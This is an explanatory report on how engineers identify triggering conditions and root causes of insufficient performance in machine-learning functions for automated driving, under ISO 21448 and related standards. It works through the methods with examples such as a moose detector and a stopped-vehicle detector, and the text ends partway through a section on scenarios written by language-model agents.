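# Triggering Conditions and Root Causes of Insufficient Performance in Machine-Learning Functions, and How Engineers Address Them

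## What triggering conditions and root causes are

A machine-learning function is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than rules written by a programmer, such as a stop-sign detector in a car. It can give a wrong output even when every part of it works as built. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that exposes a weakness in the function, such as fog or an unfamiliar animal on the road. A root cause is the reason the weakness exists, such as a missing requirement, a gap in the training data, or a sensor that could not deliver the signal. Engineers need to identify the triggering condition to know when the function will fail, and the root cause to know what to change.

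Most of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles, where the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) set it out in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in a system's intended function or in how its makers implement that function.

### The causal chain

A simple example is a car that meets a moose on the road after being trained on data with no moose in it. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the testing and certification company UL Solutions, describes the general case, in which the training set lacks one class of animal and the car later meets that animal.

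Suppose whoever specified the training data for a car's object detector left moose off the list, so the data team collected no pictures of them. That omission is the root cause. It leaves the detector unable to recognise moose reliably, which is a functional insufficiency, a weakness that can cause harm although nothing is broken. Nobody notices while the car meets only other cars and cyclists. Then a moose steps onto the road, and its presence is the triggering condition. The detector wrongly reports an empty lane, which is the AI error. The planning software therefore holds the car's speed. This is hazardous behaviour, which is a property of the whole vehicle and not of the detector. The car hits the moose, and the injuries to the people inside are the harm.

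Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. In a specification insufficiency, the stated requirements are missing, incomplete or wrong. In a performance insufficiency, the function performs worse than its task requires, for instance because a sensor's range is too short. UL Solutions counts the missing animal as a specification insufficiency because the incomplete data resulted from an incomplete specification. If the specification had named moose and the team had collected thousands of pictures of them, but the detector still missed them at dusk, that would be a performance insufficiency.

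The weakness exists whether or not anything triggers it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system works as intended in an ordinary scenario, but when a slower car is ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late. A system with no recorded failures may therefore still have a weakness that no condition has triggered yet.

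Not every AI error reaches the end of the chain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) lists object tracking over time, fusion with other sensors, and motion planning as steps between a detector and the vehicle's behaviour. Any of these can keep an error from affecting that behaviour. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through a stop-sign detector that receives many video frames of each sign, so the car has many chances to notice it. Hawkins uses this to derive a requirement that the detector find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. This is an AI safety requirement, a testable statement of what the machine-learning function must achieve for the whole system to be safe. Similarly, a dataset requirement is a testable statement of what the training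 or test data must contain, such as a minimum number of images of moose at dusk.

Harm sometimes requires two triggering conditions at once. ISO's example is a motorway assistant that steers while the driver supervises. One condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another makes the driver-monitoring camera fail to detect that the driver has stopped paying attention. The accident requires both conditions and the driver's inattention, because an attentive driver could correct the steering and a working monitor could alert an inattentive one.

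ISO calls a circumstance a "potential" triggering condition until engineers have shown that it can start such a sequence. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that the standard's definitions are circular, because hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency are all defined in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which has no definition independent of them. The objection is logically fair, but in practice a team breaks the circle by setting a physical limit, such as how hard and how long a car may brake for no reason. ISO allows for this in its notes on the acceptance criterion, which is the level of remaining risk that the developer has justified as acceptable for the whole system.

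### Faults, insufficiencies and the three standards

Suppose the car hits the moose because its camera has failed. The outcome is the same, but the cause is now a fault, meaning that a part no longer meets its specification. A mechanic can restore the car to its intended state by replacing the camera. If the detector can't recognize moose, a new unit with the same software will have the same problem.

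Car makers handle the two cases under different standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, both random hardware failures and systematic ones such as programming mistakes, on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as specified. ISO 21448 doesn't rely on that assumption and covers functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO acknowledges that one could regard an insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault, but keeps it separate because the remedies differ. The standards also overlap, since ISO lists the effects of weather under both.

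The two standards can lead to different risk ratings for the same function. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, examine a constructed example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its perception software could misjudge an unsuitable road as suitable and switch the feature on. Their ISO 26262 analysis put this hazard in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their ISO 21448 analysis found that the same feature could cause severe injuries in a situation that drivers can normally, but not always, control, so the remaining risk needed closer examination. The example shows why a low rating for faults is weak evidence that a learned component is safe.

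In December 2024 ISO added a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts ISO 26262 to deal with faults in AI elements and extends ISO 21448 to deal with their insufficiencies. It also covers functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes its causal chain, in which a triggering condition may activate either a fault or a functional insufficiency. From here on, this report uses "triggering condition" only for conditions that activate insufficiencies, as in ISO 21448.

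*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper finds that this conversion cannot yet be taken for granted for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person.

All three documents are current, but ISO is revising them, so some of the terms below may change. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies, and a draft replacement for its software part is out for comment. ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, from June 2022, and its successor was a working draft as of July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered the first part, on definitions and concepts, of a successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

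### Why learned functions make the chain central

In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a wrong output to a line of code or a sentence in the specification. When a trained detector misses a moose, there is no such line to find, because the detector's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusted to fit examples. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) attributes this difficulty to the use of training data in place of a detailed specification. The usual checks for software errors, such as division by zero, still help with the program that runs the model, but they do little against weaknesses in the model itself.

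Burton also gives the safety claim a mathematical form. Let $I$ be the set of possible inputs, $A(i)$ the statement that input $i$ meets the assumptions about the car's surroundings, and $G(i, M(i))$ the statement that the system's output $M(i)$ meets its safety guarantees. The ideal is

$$\forall i \in I:\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

In words: whenever the assumptions hold, the output is good enough. Nobody can prove this for every scene a road may offer, so engineers settle for a probability. Among inputs that meet the assumptions, the share with a good enough output must reach a required level:

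$$P\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) \geq \text{required level}$$

This share depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and nobody knows that distribution exactly for open roads. Suppose one image in a million shows a moose and the detector misses every moose. Its success rate drops by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, which is too little for an ordinary test to detect. A function can therefore have an excellent average success rate and still fail completely under one condition. For this reason, Burton allows for requirements on how errors are distributed, for example that no class of input may have far more errors than the others.

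In Burton's model, developers can prevent an insufficiency from leading to an unsafe action by removing its cause before release or by catching the resulting error during operation. To catch errors, they can use a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, outputs or surroundings and reports when the function should not be relied on.

### The operational design domain and the four groups of situations

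The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, including kinds of road, weather, speeds and times of day. If that domain includes forest roads in moose country, it includes moose, even if no one listed them. A driver can use the system outside its domain, for example by switching on a motorway function in a town, where it fails to react to a stop sign. ISO treats such misuse itself as a potential triggering condition.

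ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the numbering that most texts use for these areas. The aim is to reduce the risk in area 2 (known and hazardous) and area 3 (unknown and hazardous).

| Group | Example | What shrinks it |
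|---|---|---|
| Area 1: known, not hazardous | A car ahead in daylight, which the detector finds in every test | Nothing; this group should grow |
| Area 2: known, hazardous | The moose, once testers have seen the detector miss it | A new requirement that removes the weakness, or a restriction |
| Area 3: unknown, hazardous | The moose, before anyone thought of it | Analysis of the design, study of test failures, simulation, field monitoring |
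| Area 4: unknown, not hazardous | An odd-looking trailer that nobody tested and the detector handles well | The same search, as a by-product |

Discovering the moose problem moves it from area 3 to area 2, where engineers can address it, but doesn't by itself make a car safer. Tracing the root cause can move other situations too, since a team that finds moose missing from the data will probably also check for elk and reindeer. Area 3 is the hard one because it contains situations nobody has thought of, which can't be counted. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the whole method of ISO 21448 as reducing area 3 until no unreasonable risk remains.

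### Two meanings of "performance limitation"

The phrase "performance limitation" has two nearly opposite senses in this literature. UL Solutions uses it for a weakness in the AI system itself, and Burton uses it for a weakness within a trained model. Elsewhere it means a remedy in which engineers deliberately limit a function's performance, for example by lowering the car's top speed in fog. So a "performance limitation in fog" may mean that the detector works poorly in fog, or that the developer has made the car drive slowly as a result.

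This report uses "performance insufficiency" for the weakness and "restriction" for the remedy. A restriction is a deliberate limit on what the function may do, or where and when it may do it, while a triggering condition holds. Two other synonyms are common. ISO 21448 uses "output insufficiency" for the wrong output a component produces when a condition activates its weakness, which this report calls an "AI error." *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses "functional gap" for what ISO calls a functional insufficiency.

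### The order of the work

Engineers first identify candidate triggering conditions by reasoning about the design and studying what went wrong in tests and simulations. They then test each candidate, because people can misjudge which circumstances affect a detector. When a condition lowers performance, they trace the drop to its root cause, which may lie in the requirements, the data, the model or the sensor.

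The team can then fix the weakness by writing a new AI safety requirement or dataset requirement and changing the function to meet it, or it can restrict the function while the condition holds. People outside the AI team often have a say in this choice. Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell those responsible for the wider system when the AI component falls short of its requirements, and in which part of its input space. The wider system may have another sensor that detects moose well.

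After release, the developer monitors the function in the field, collecting and analysing evidence about it in use. A triggering condition found this way goes back to the start of the sequence, but cars on the road may already be encountering it.

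## Listing candidate conditions by analysing the design

Engineers can start listing triggering conditions before the function is built by analysing what it has to do, how its parts fit together and where it will run. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers this work under separate headings for planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. In the clause's final step, engineers estimate whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable.

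### The methods in Clause 7

The clause lists methods to choose from rather than a fixed procedure. Six of them are easy to illustrate with one component, a camera-based detector that must find stopped vehicles ahead on a motorway.

The team checks each requirement for omissions, such as "detect stopped cars" leaving out trailers. It also goes through the roads, weather and speeds that the operational design domain permits, and notices, for example, that motorways have tunnels. Boundary values are the extremes of those ranges, such as the highest permitted speed in the lowest light. To analyse the architecture, the team examines how components depend on one another, for example whether spray from a lorry would blind the camera and its backup sensor together. Common triggering conditions come from lists that others have compiled for similar systems, and most of these lists probably include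 low sun. Field experience means crash reports and complaints about earlier models.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* identifies four more methods from ISO's list as relevant to its planning software: analysis of functional dependencies, of algorithms and their decisions, of interfaces, and of actuators. The paper finds that the standard describes its techniques only in very general terms, so a team has to work out how each one applies to its own component. The annexes in the 2021 draft give more help, with examples of how to adapt established safety analyses for this purpose and a separate section on systems-theoretic process analysis.

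### From an unsafe command to a candidate condition

In systems-theoretic process analysis, engineers start with the accident and work back to the circumstances that could cause it. They assume that a car becomes dangerous when a controller gives a wrong command or fails to give a necessary one. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, sets out the steps. The same steps work for the stopped-vehicle detector.

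The team first names the loss it wants to prevent, here a collision with the back of a stopped vehicle, and the command that affects it, "brake". It then lists the variables that describe the context in which the software gives or withholds that command. These might be what is ahead (nothing, a moving vehicle or a stopped one), whether it is within braking distance, and whether the road is wet, which makes 12 combinations. The team checks each combination against guide words for the ways a command can go wrong, such as missing, unneeded or too late. The original method has four guide words and Becker and colleagues used six, which would mean 72 checks here.

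Many of the results can be merged. For example, failing to brake for a stopped vehicle within braking distance is unsafe on both wet and dry roads, so the road surface can be omitted. The resulting unsafe control action is that the software does not command braking when a stopped vehicle is within braking distance.

Next, the team follows the signal back from the brakes to the camera, looking for reasons why working software would do that, called causal scenarios. The tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, may delete the stopped vehicle when another vehicle close to it drives away. The software may recognise a lorry's cab but not its flatbed trailer. The camera may have no clear view. All three have counterparts in Becker and colleagues' list. Finally, the team lists the candidate conditions, which are the circumstances on the road that would produce each scenario: a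 van pulling out from behind a stopped lorry, an empty flatbed, or spray from the next lane.

### Guide words on the detector's output

Starting at the detector itself is quicker. The team writes down the intended output, "a vehicle in this lane at this distance", and uses guide words to think of ways the real output could differ. Engineers call this a hazard and operability study. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) suggest the guide words "no", "more" and "less" for finding deviations in a car's behaviour, such as its braking. The table below applies those words, and "late", to the detector.

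| Guide word | Wrong output | Likely behaviour of the car | Candidate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No vehicle, although one is there | Does not brake | Low sun behind the vehicle; an overturned lorry showing its underside |
| Less | Only part of the vehicle | Plans to stop behind the cab and hits the trailer | A low, empty flatbed |
| More | A vehicle where there is none | Brakes hard, and the car behind may hit it | The shadow of a bridge; a car pictured on the back of a van |
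| Late | The right vehicle, but only at close range | Brakes late and hard | The crest of a hill; spray that suddenly clears |

A team can fill in such a table in an afternoon and use the same guide words later to examine a dataset. The weakness is that each row describes one wrong output at one moment, and the car can still drive safely despite some of these errors.

### One missed frame and a run of misses

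If the detector misses a stopped vehicle in a single frame, the car stops braking for a fraction of a second and then brakes slightly harder to compensate. If the misses continue, eventually even full braking cannot stop the car in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore look for dangerous patterns of errors over time rather than single errors. Their STEAM model describes how such error sequences lead to hazardous behaviour, and their MoSAFE method identifies which patterns are dangerous in a particular design.

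Engineers using MoSAFE work backwards from a crash to the missed detections that could cause it. They model the manoeuvre and find which interruptions of braking would cause a crash, then which tracker outputs would cause those interruptions, and finally which misses by the detector would cause those outputs. A typical tracker keeps a vehicle on its list through a few missed frames, so it can compensate for the detector's misses but doesn't add any. A limit on the detector's misses is therefore safe for the car, though it may be stricter than necessary.

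In the worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a vehicle that has stopped 117.5 metres ahead, and should stop 5 metres short of it. At speed $v$ and distance $d$, the braking it needs is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - 5)}$$

Braking starts at a gentle 1 m/s², and the car can manage 8 m/s². Without errors, the approach takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten per second. In the model, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² back towards its set speed whenever it loses track of the other vehicle. An interruption must last at least 1.97 seconds to cause a collision, so fewer than 19 missed frames out of 150 cannot cause one. With fewer than 35 missed frames, no collision can reach the most severe injury class.

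The timing of the misses matters as much as their number. On these figures, a 1.97-second interruption ends in contact only if it comes late, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 metres from the stopped vehicle. The car then speeds up to 4.5 m/s and covers 7 of those metres before it brakes again, and it needs all of the remaining distance to stop. Scattered misses are less dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds cause an impact at 6 m/s, but a single badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds causes the same impact.

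Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on real driving software in a simulator, using a lidar (laser ranging) detector rather than a camera-based one. An undisturbed approach lasted 56 frames, and their model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused a collision in every run. The model therefore underestimated the safe number of misses by seven, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less sharply during the misses than the car in the model. They had already used the model to find the worst moment for the misses, so the whole check took only 500 runs and 7.5 hours on one desktop computer.

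These figures also show why triggering conditions matter more than the average error rate. If a detector missed 5% of frames at random, the chance of it missing 24 or more of 56 frames would be less than one in a quadrillion. Dangerous runs of misses come from something that lasts for much of the approach, such as low sun or an odd-looking vehicle, so a candidate condition that persists is more worrying than one that comes and goes.

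STEAM also helps to shorten the list, because a triggering condition must affect what the sensors receive. The colour of the stopped vehicle changes the camera image, so it is a candidate. Road friction doesn't, but it can turn a late stop into a crash, so it belongs in the estimate of harm.

The backward reasoning stops at the neural network, because it is usually infeasible to work out which images would cause 24 misses, so from there the method relies on tests. The method also doesn't suit systems made mainly of neural networks, because engineers cannot interpret many of the signals passed between their parts.

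### What each method found in a trajectory planner

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* applies seven of the Clause 7 methods to a trajectory planner for German motorways, which lets readers compare how much each method finds. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner chooses a path for the next six seconds by solving an optimisation problem, not by using a learned model. The methods that examine the algorithm may find less in a learned function, such as a trained detector, because engineers cannot read it the way they can read the planner's equations.

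| Method, in order of use | New conditions | New insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain, use cases and scenarios | 8 | 7 |
| Architecture | 5 | 2 |
| Functional dependencies | 2 | 1 |
| Algorithms and their outputs | 4 | 4 |
| Boundary values | 3 | 0 |
| Common triggering conditions | 4 | 0 |
| Environment and location | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 14 |

The order favours the methods listed first, because each finding counts only for the first method that produced it. Even so, brainstorming about the environment produced the most conditions and no new insufficiency, while the three methods that look inside the system (architecture, dependencies and algorithms) produced half of the insufficiencies from 11 conditions. A team that only brainstorms about roads and weather may find many ways to trigger a few weaknesses it already knows about.

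Some of the findings probably would not have come from a list of bad weather conditions. The planner could not help form the gap that drivers open for ambulances in a traffic jam. The planner and the controller that follows its path both correct the car's position, so in a gust on a bridge their corrections could conflict and make the car sway. The optimiser may also, for numerical reasons, fail to find a safe path when one exists, an insufficiency with no known triggering condition.

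### The US study of a highway chauffeur

Becker and colleagues analysed a generic "highway chauffeur", a system that drives on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. They considered only keeping to a lane and changing lanes, and found four hazards:

- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes lanes into an occupied space.
- It gets stuck partway through a lane change.
- It interferes with a more important safety system, such as automatic emergency braking.

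They then listed 59 "triggering events", the term then in use, that stem from limits of the system. Ten concern the camera, 6 the radar, 4 satellite positioning and maps, 35 the algorithms and 4 the system as a whole. A further 22 concern misuse and how the car communicates with its driver. In one example, the unsafe control action is steering away from the centre of the lane, and a causal scenario is that the software mistakes skid marks for a lane line.

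By today's definitions, many of the 59 entries are weaknesses or errors rather than triggering conditions. For example, one entry is that the camera may have trouble telling apart objects that are close together and moving at similar speeds. That is a functional insufficiency, and a traffic jam would be the triggering condition. The study's appendix fills in many of the missing conditions by matching entries to circumstances from US records of fatal crashes. The records also led to new entries, such as the possibility that the car ahead may be swerving while the system follows it because lane markings are missing.

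A manufacturer may already have done part of this work. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) used both systems-theoretic process analysis and guide words to look for the effects of faults. Becker and colleagues compared their results with that earlier work and found that one set of unsafe control actions could be used both to analyse faults and to list candidate conditions. Their own study included no simulation or testing, and they say that the list is incomplete.

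### Where the lists go wrong

All of these methods depend on what the people using them can imagine. A team that forgot moose when it specified the training data could easily forget them again in a brainstorming session. Crash records help, as do data-driven searches, which can find conditions nobody thought of. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, argues that there is no mature method yet for systematically identifying triggering conditions, and proposes a tool built on an ontology, a structured map of scenarios, insufficiencies and dangerous manoeuvres. Such a tool should make it harder to overlook a known factor, but someone still has to add each factor to the ontology.

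The lists also grow too long to test. One of the ten camera entries in the highway-chauffeur study is that poor visibility may degrade the camera's performance. The appendix lists 12 circumstances that could directly cause this, such as fog and dusk, and 40 that could make the situation more challenging, such as a narrow lane. Pairing each of the 12 with each of the 40 gives 480 combinations for one entry out of 59.

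The planner study proposed simulating extreme values of road, vehicle and manoeuvre parameters, but found the number of combinations intractable and limited the plan to pairs. Twenty parameters with two extremes each have over a million full combinations but only 760 pairs. Testing only pairs will miss any weakness that appears only when three parameters are extreme. The simulations have not yet been run, so even the pairs are still predictions. The study also borrowed conditions from work on a lane-keeping system, and it remains unclear whether many of these would affect the planner or some other part of the car.

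Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers need to identify triggering conditions at all. A detector may miss an object because of its background, or because of image noise that nobody can describe, and proving the cause would require images that differ in that respect alone. To avoid having to prove causes, they propose dividing the operational design domain into classes of situation, measuring how often dangerous error patterns occur in each, and adding up the risk. But someone still has to choose the classes, and if none of them covers moose, the average will hide the detector's failures to detect moose. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of known triggering conditions can guide this choice, and that knowing the cause may help engineers to fix the weakness. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a list as complete, but engineers still have reason to make one.

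### Ranking the candidates

A team that cannot test everything has to decide what to test first. Becker and colleagues kept any hazardous event that could injure someone and that people could not easily control. All 20 of their events passed this simple screen, partly because they assumed the driver was not paying attention. A screen like this can remove trivial cases but doesn't rank the rest.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method allows a finer ranking. For each condition, the rate of dangerous error patterns is

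$$\text{rate} = P(\text{dangerous pattern} \mid \text{condition}) \times \text{rate of the condition}$$

Suppose that one in 200 approaches to a stopped vehicle happens in fog, and that fog causes a dangerous run of misses in one of every 10,000 such approaches. Fog then causes one dangerous run in every 2 million approaches. Suppose also that the stopped vehicle is an overturned lorry in one approach in a million, and that the detector misses half of these lorries. Overturned lorries then also cause one dangerous run in every 2 million approaches. The rare condition therefore matters as much as the common one, and it should rank first if cars tend to hit the lorry at higher speed, because those collisions are more severe.

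Traffic and crash records can give a rough idea of how often a condition occurs. The probability of a dangerous pattern is much harder to estimate, and before any tests it is mostly a guess. Engineers therefore have good reason to start with conditions that could cause severe harm and where the guesses differ most, since testing one of these can change the ranking the most.

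## Finding conditions from test failures and simulation

Once a function is trained, engineers can also start from its errors and work back to the conditions behind them. They run the detector on labelled test images, collect the ones it gets wrong, and look for what those images have in common. This can reveal conditions nobody thought to list, but a shared feature is only a candidate cause, because it may merely occur alongside the real one.

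Many engineers look for the conditions behind test failures by eye. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) describes this as expensive and error-prone. An engineer may notice that the faces in the failing images are all turned left but miss that the light also comes from a particular angle. Algorithms can help by comparing error rates across labelled attributes, clustering failures that the network processes in similar ways, or searching a simulator for more failures.

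### Comparing error rates across attributes

The most direct algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose attributes that might matter, such as lighting, distance and clothing colour. The operational design domain is a good source.
2. Label every object in the test set with its attributes.
3. Calculate the error rate for each attribute and each combination of attributes.
4. Rank the groups by how far their error rate exceeds the average and by how many objects they contain.

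If a detector misses 4% of all pedestrians but 15% of those in dark clothing at dusk, that combination becomes a candidate condition.

Labelling is the most laborious step. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automates it with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP labels portraits well but makes more mistakes with pedestrians in street scenes, who may be badly lit or partly hidden. These mistakes mix the groups, which can make a weakness look smaller than it is.

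Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. Let $e_1$ be the miss rate among pedestrians labelled "dark clothing" and $e_0$ the miss rate among the others. Let $q$ be the share of "dark clothing" labels that are right, and $r$ the share of the other labels that are right. The miss rate for pedestrians who really wear dark clothing is then

$$\frac{e_1 r - e_0(1-q)}{q + r - 1}$$

With $e_1$ = 20%, $e_0$ = 8%, $q$ = 0.7 and $r$ = 0.9, the result is 26%, so the faulty labels had made the problem look smaller than it was. The formula assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to CLIP's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that they are sometimes related, probably because some cases, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van, are hard for both models.

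Another difficulty is that searching combinations of attributes takes a great deal of computing when there are many attributes, as *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) notes. Searching more combinations also produces more false alarms, since some groups will have high error rates by chance. And the search can't find a condition that is missing from the list of attributes.

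### Letting language models propose the groups

A language model can extend that list. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from Apple, uses one to suggest circumstances that could make an object hard to detect, and to derive more from descriptions of the images in the dataset. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each suggestion. The method keeps a suggestion only if errors become more common as the score rises. It kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", but there were too few images to test cars largely hidden by trees.

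To evaluate the method, three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors on real photographs and defined 21 groups of errors. For each group, the team checked how many of the ten images that the method ranked highest belonged to it. On average, 7.3 did, compared with 6.3 for HiBug2, an earlier method that combines simple tags. The new method produced 102 groups, 74% of which were related to one the researchers had defined, compared with 36% of the 3,666 groups HiBug2 produced.

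These groups describe real errors, which people had confirmed independently. However, suggestions from the language model's general knowledge scored 6.2 out of ten on their own, while those derived from the dataset scored 2.1. The method may therefore work better for recalling familiar difficulties than for discovering unusual ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one of the groups was useful by retraining a detector with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right images and how much from the different training method.

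### Finding scenes that known conditions do not explain

Engineers can also model the conditions they already know about and look for errors that don't fit the model. Adee, Gansch and colleagues developed such a method at the car supplier Bosch and applied it to a lidar-based vehicle detector (*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, 2023).

Experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In this one, weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections, which in turn can make the detector miss a vehicle. It can also miss a vehicle that is partly hidden or partly outside the sensor's view. The probabilities come from counting cases in recorded drives:

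$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{conditions}) = \frac{\text{vehicles missed under those conditions}}{\text{all vehicles under those conditions}}$$

The method then looks for surprising outcomes in separate test data. Suppose the detector misses a fully visible vehicle, and only 1% of outcomes in the training data were at least as improbable. The miss then has a p-value of about 0.01. Adee and colleagues treat outcomes with p-values below 0.05 as surprising, and flag a scene if more than 5% of its data points are surprising. On average, this flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine.

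Two experts studied the flagged scenes and suggested new conditions, such as dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer. They attributed eight cases to labelling errors, which are problems with the test data rather than triggering conditions.

To test a suggestion, the team adds it to the network, recalculates the probabilities and counts the flagged scenes again. If the suggestion helps to explain the errors, fewer scenes should be flagged as surprising.

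| Change to the Bayesian network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed vehicles | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects how hidden vehicles are | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) affects missed vehicles | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Motorway or town affects missed vehicles | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
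| Being partly out of view no longer affects missed vehicles | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The motorway result was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from towns. The team could not test cars on trailers because nobody had labelled them.

The data came from real roads, so the link between dense traffic and missed vehicles is a real pattern, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that some third factor may explain both. An engineer would still need to find out what about dense traffic makes the detector fail.

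### Clustering failures by internal features

Clustering doesn't require a list of conditions. Between receiving an image and giving an answer, a neural network calculates many intermediate numbers, called features. Images that it processes in similar ways have similar features, so failures with the same cause may lie close together. The algorithm is short:

1. Run the failing images through a network and record their features.
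2. Measure the distance between the features of each pair of images.
3. Group the images that are close together.
4. Have a person or another model describe what each group has in common.

The last step is the weakest. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that it's often unclear which property defines a cluster, so developers don't know what new images to collect. Some methods use CLIP's features, which make clusters easier to describe. But *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that because these descriptions come from a model with no connection to the internal logic of the one being tested, they may be wrong about why it failed.

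A fixed test set also limits what clustering can find. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which studies image generators, notes that such sets cover some situations much better than others and make it hard to isolate the factor behind a failure. If every foggy image was taken at the same bridge, clustering cannot show whether the fog or the bridge caused the errors.

### Searching a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can keep the bridge and remove the fog. They can also have a program search for failures:

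1. Describe each scene as a list of parameters, such as the angle of the light and the position of each object.
2. Generate some scenes, run the function on them and score how close each one comes to a failure.
3. Keep the scenes with the best scores, then combine and alter their parameters to produce new ones.
4. Repeat until the time runs out, and look for parameter values that the failures share.

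Sometimes varying one parameter in simulation is enough to find a triggering condition. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* describes earlier work with a modified version of the driving simulator CARLA, in which pedestrian detection worsened steadily as the distance to the pedestrian increased.

Engineers can vary known conditions in the same way. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts with a scenario in clear weather on dry asphalt and adds a single condition, which makes the origin of any hazard easier to identify. The paper's example is a robot vehicle that brakes when its lidar detects an obstacle. With the robot's top speed of 50 km/h, a response time of one second and braking of 5 m/s², the paper's formula gives a safe distance of about 40 metres. Snow therefore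 becomes dangerous when it cuts the lidar's range below 40 metres. Rain can be dangerous even if the range stays the same, because a wet road can weaken the braking. If braking fell to 4 m/s², the robot would need about 46 metres.

Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, apply this idea in a test matrix. They define each condition by limits on measurable quantities. Heavy snow, for instance, means visibility of at most 500 metres, with road friction reduced by a factor of 0.8. For heavy snow at night, the tool combines the limits for both conditions and uses the stricter one where they overlap. It then compares the results with performance in normal conditions to confirm that the condition affects performance and to find the value at which the effect begins.

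This threshold is more useful than the name of the condition, because "heavy snow" includes visibility of both 400 metres and 30 metres, and the robot may stop safely at 400 but not at 30. The paper describes the tool but gives no measured thresholds.

### Scenarios written by language-model agents

Language models can also write the scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* tests a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model writes the layouts, a second checks them and suggests changes, and the first revises them. The simulator runs each layout 50 times. If the robot completes the task 45 times or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or on average reaches less than three quarters of the tiles, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for something new.

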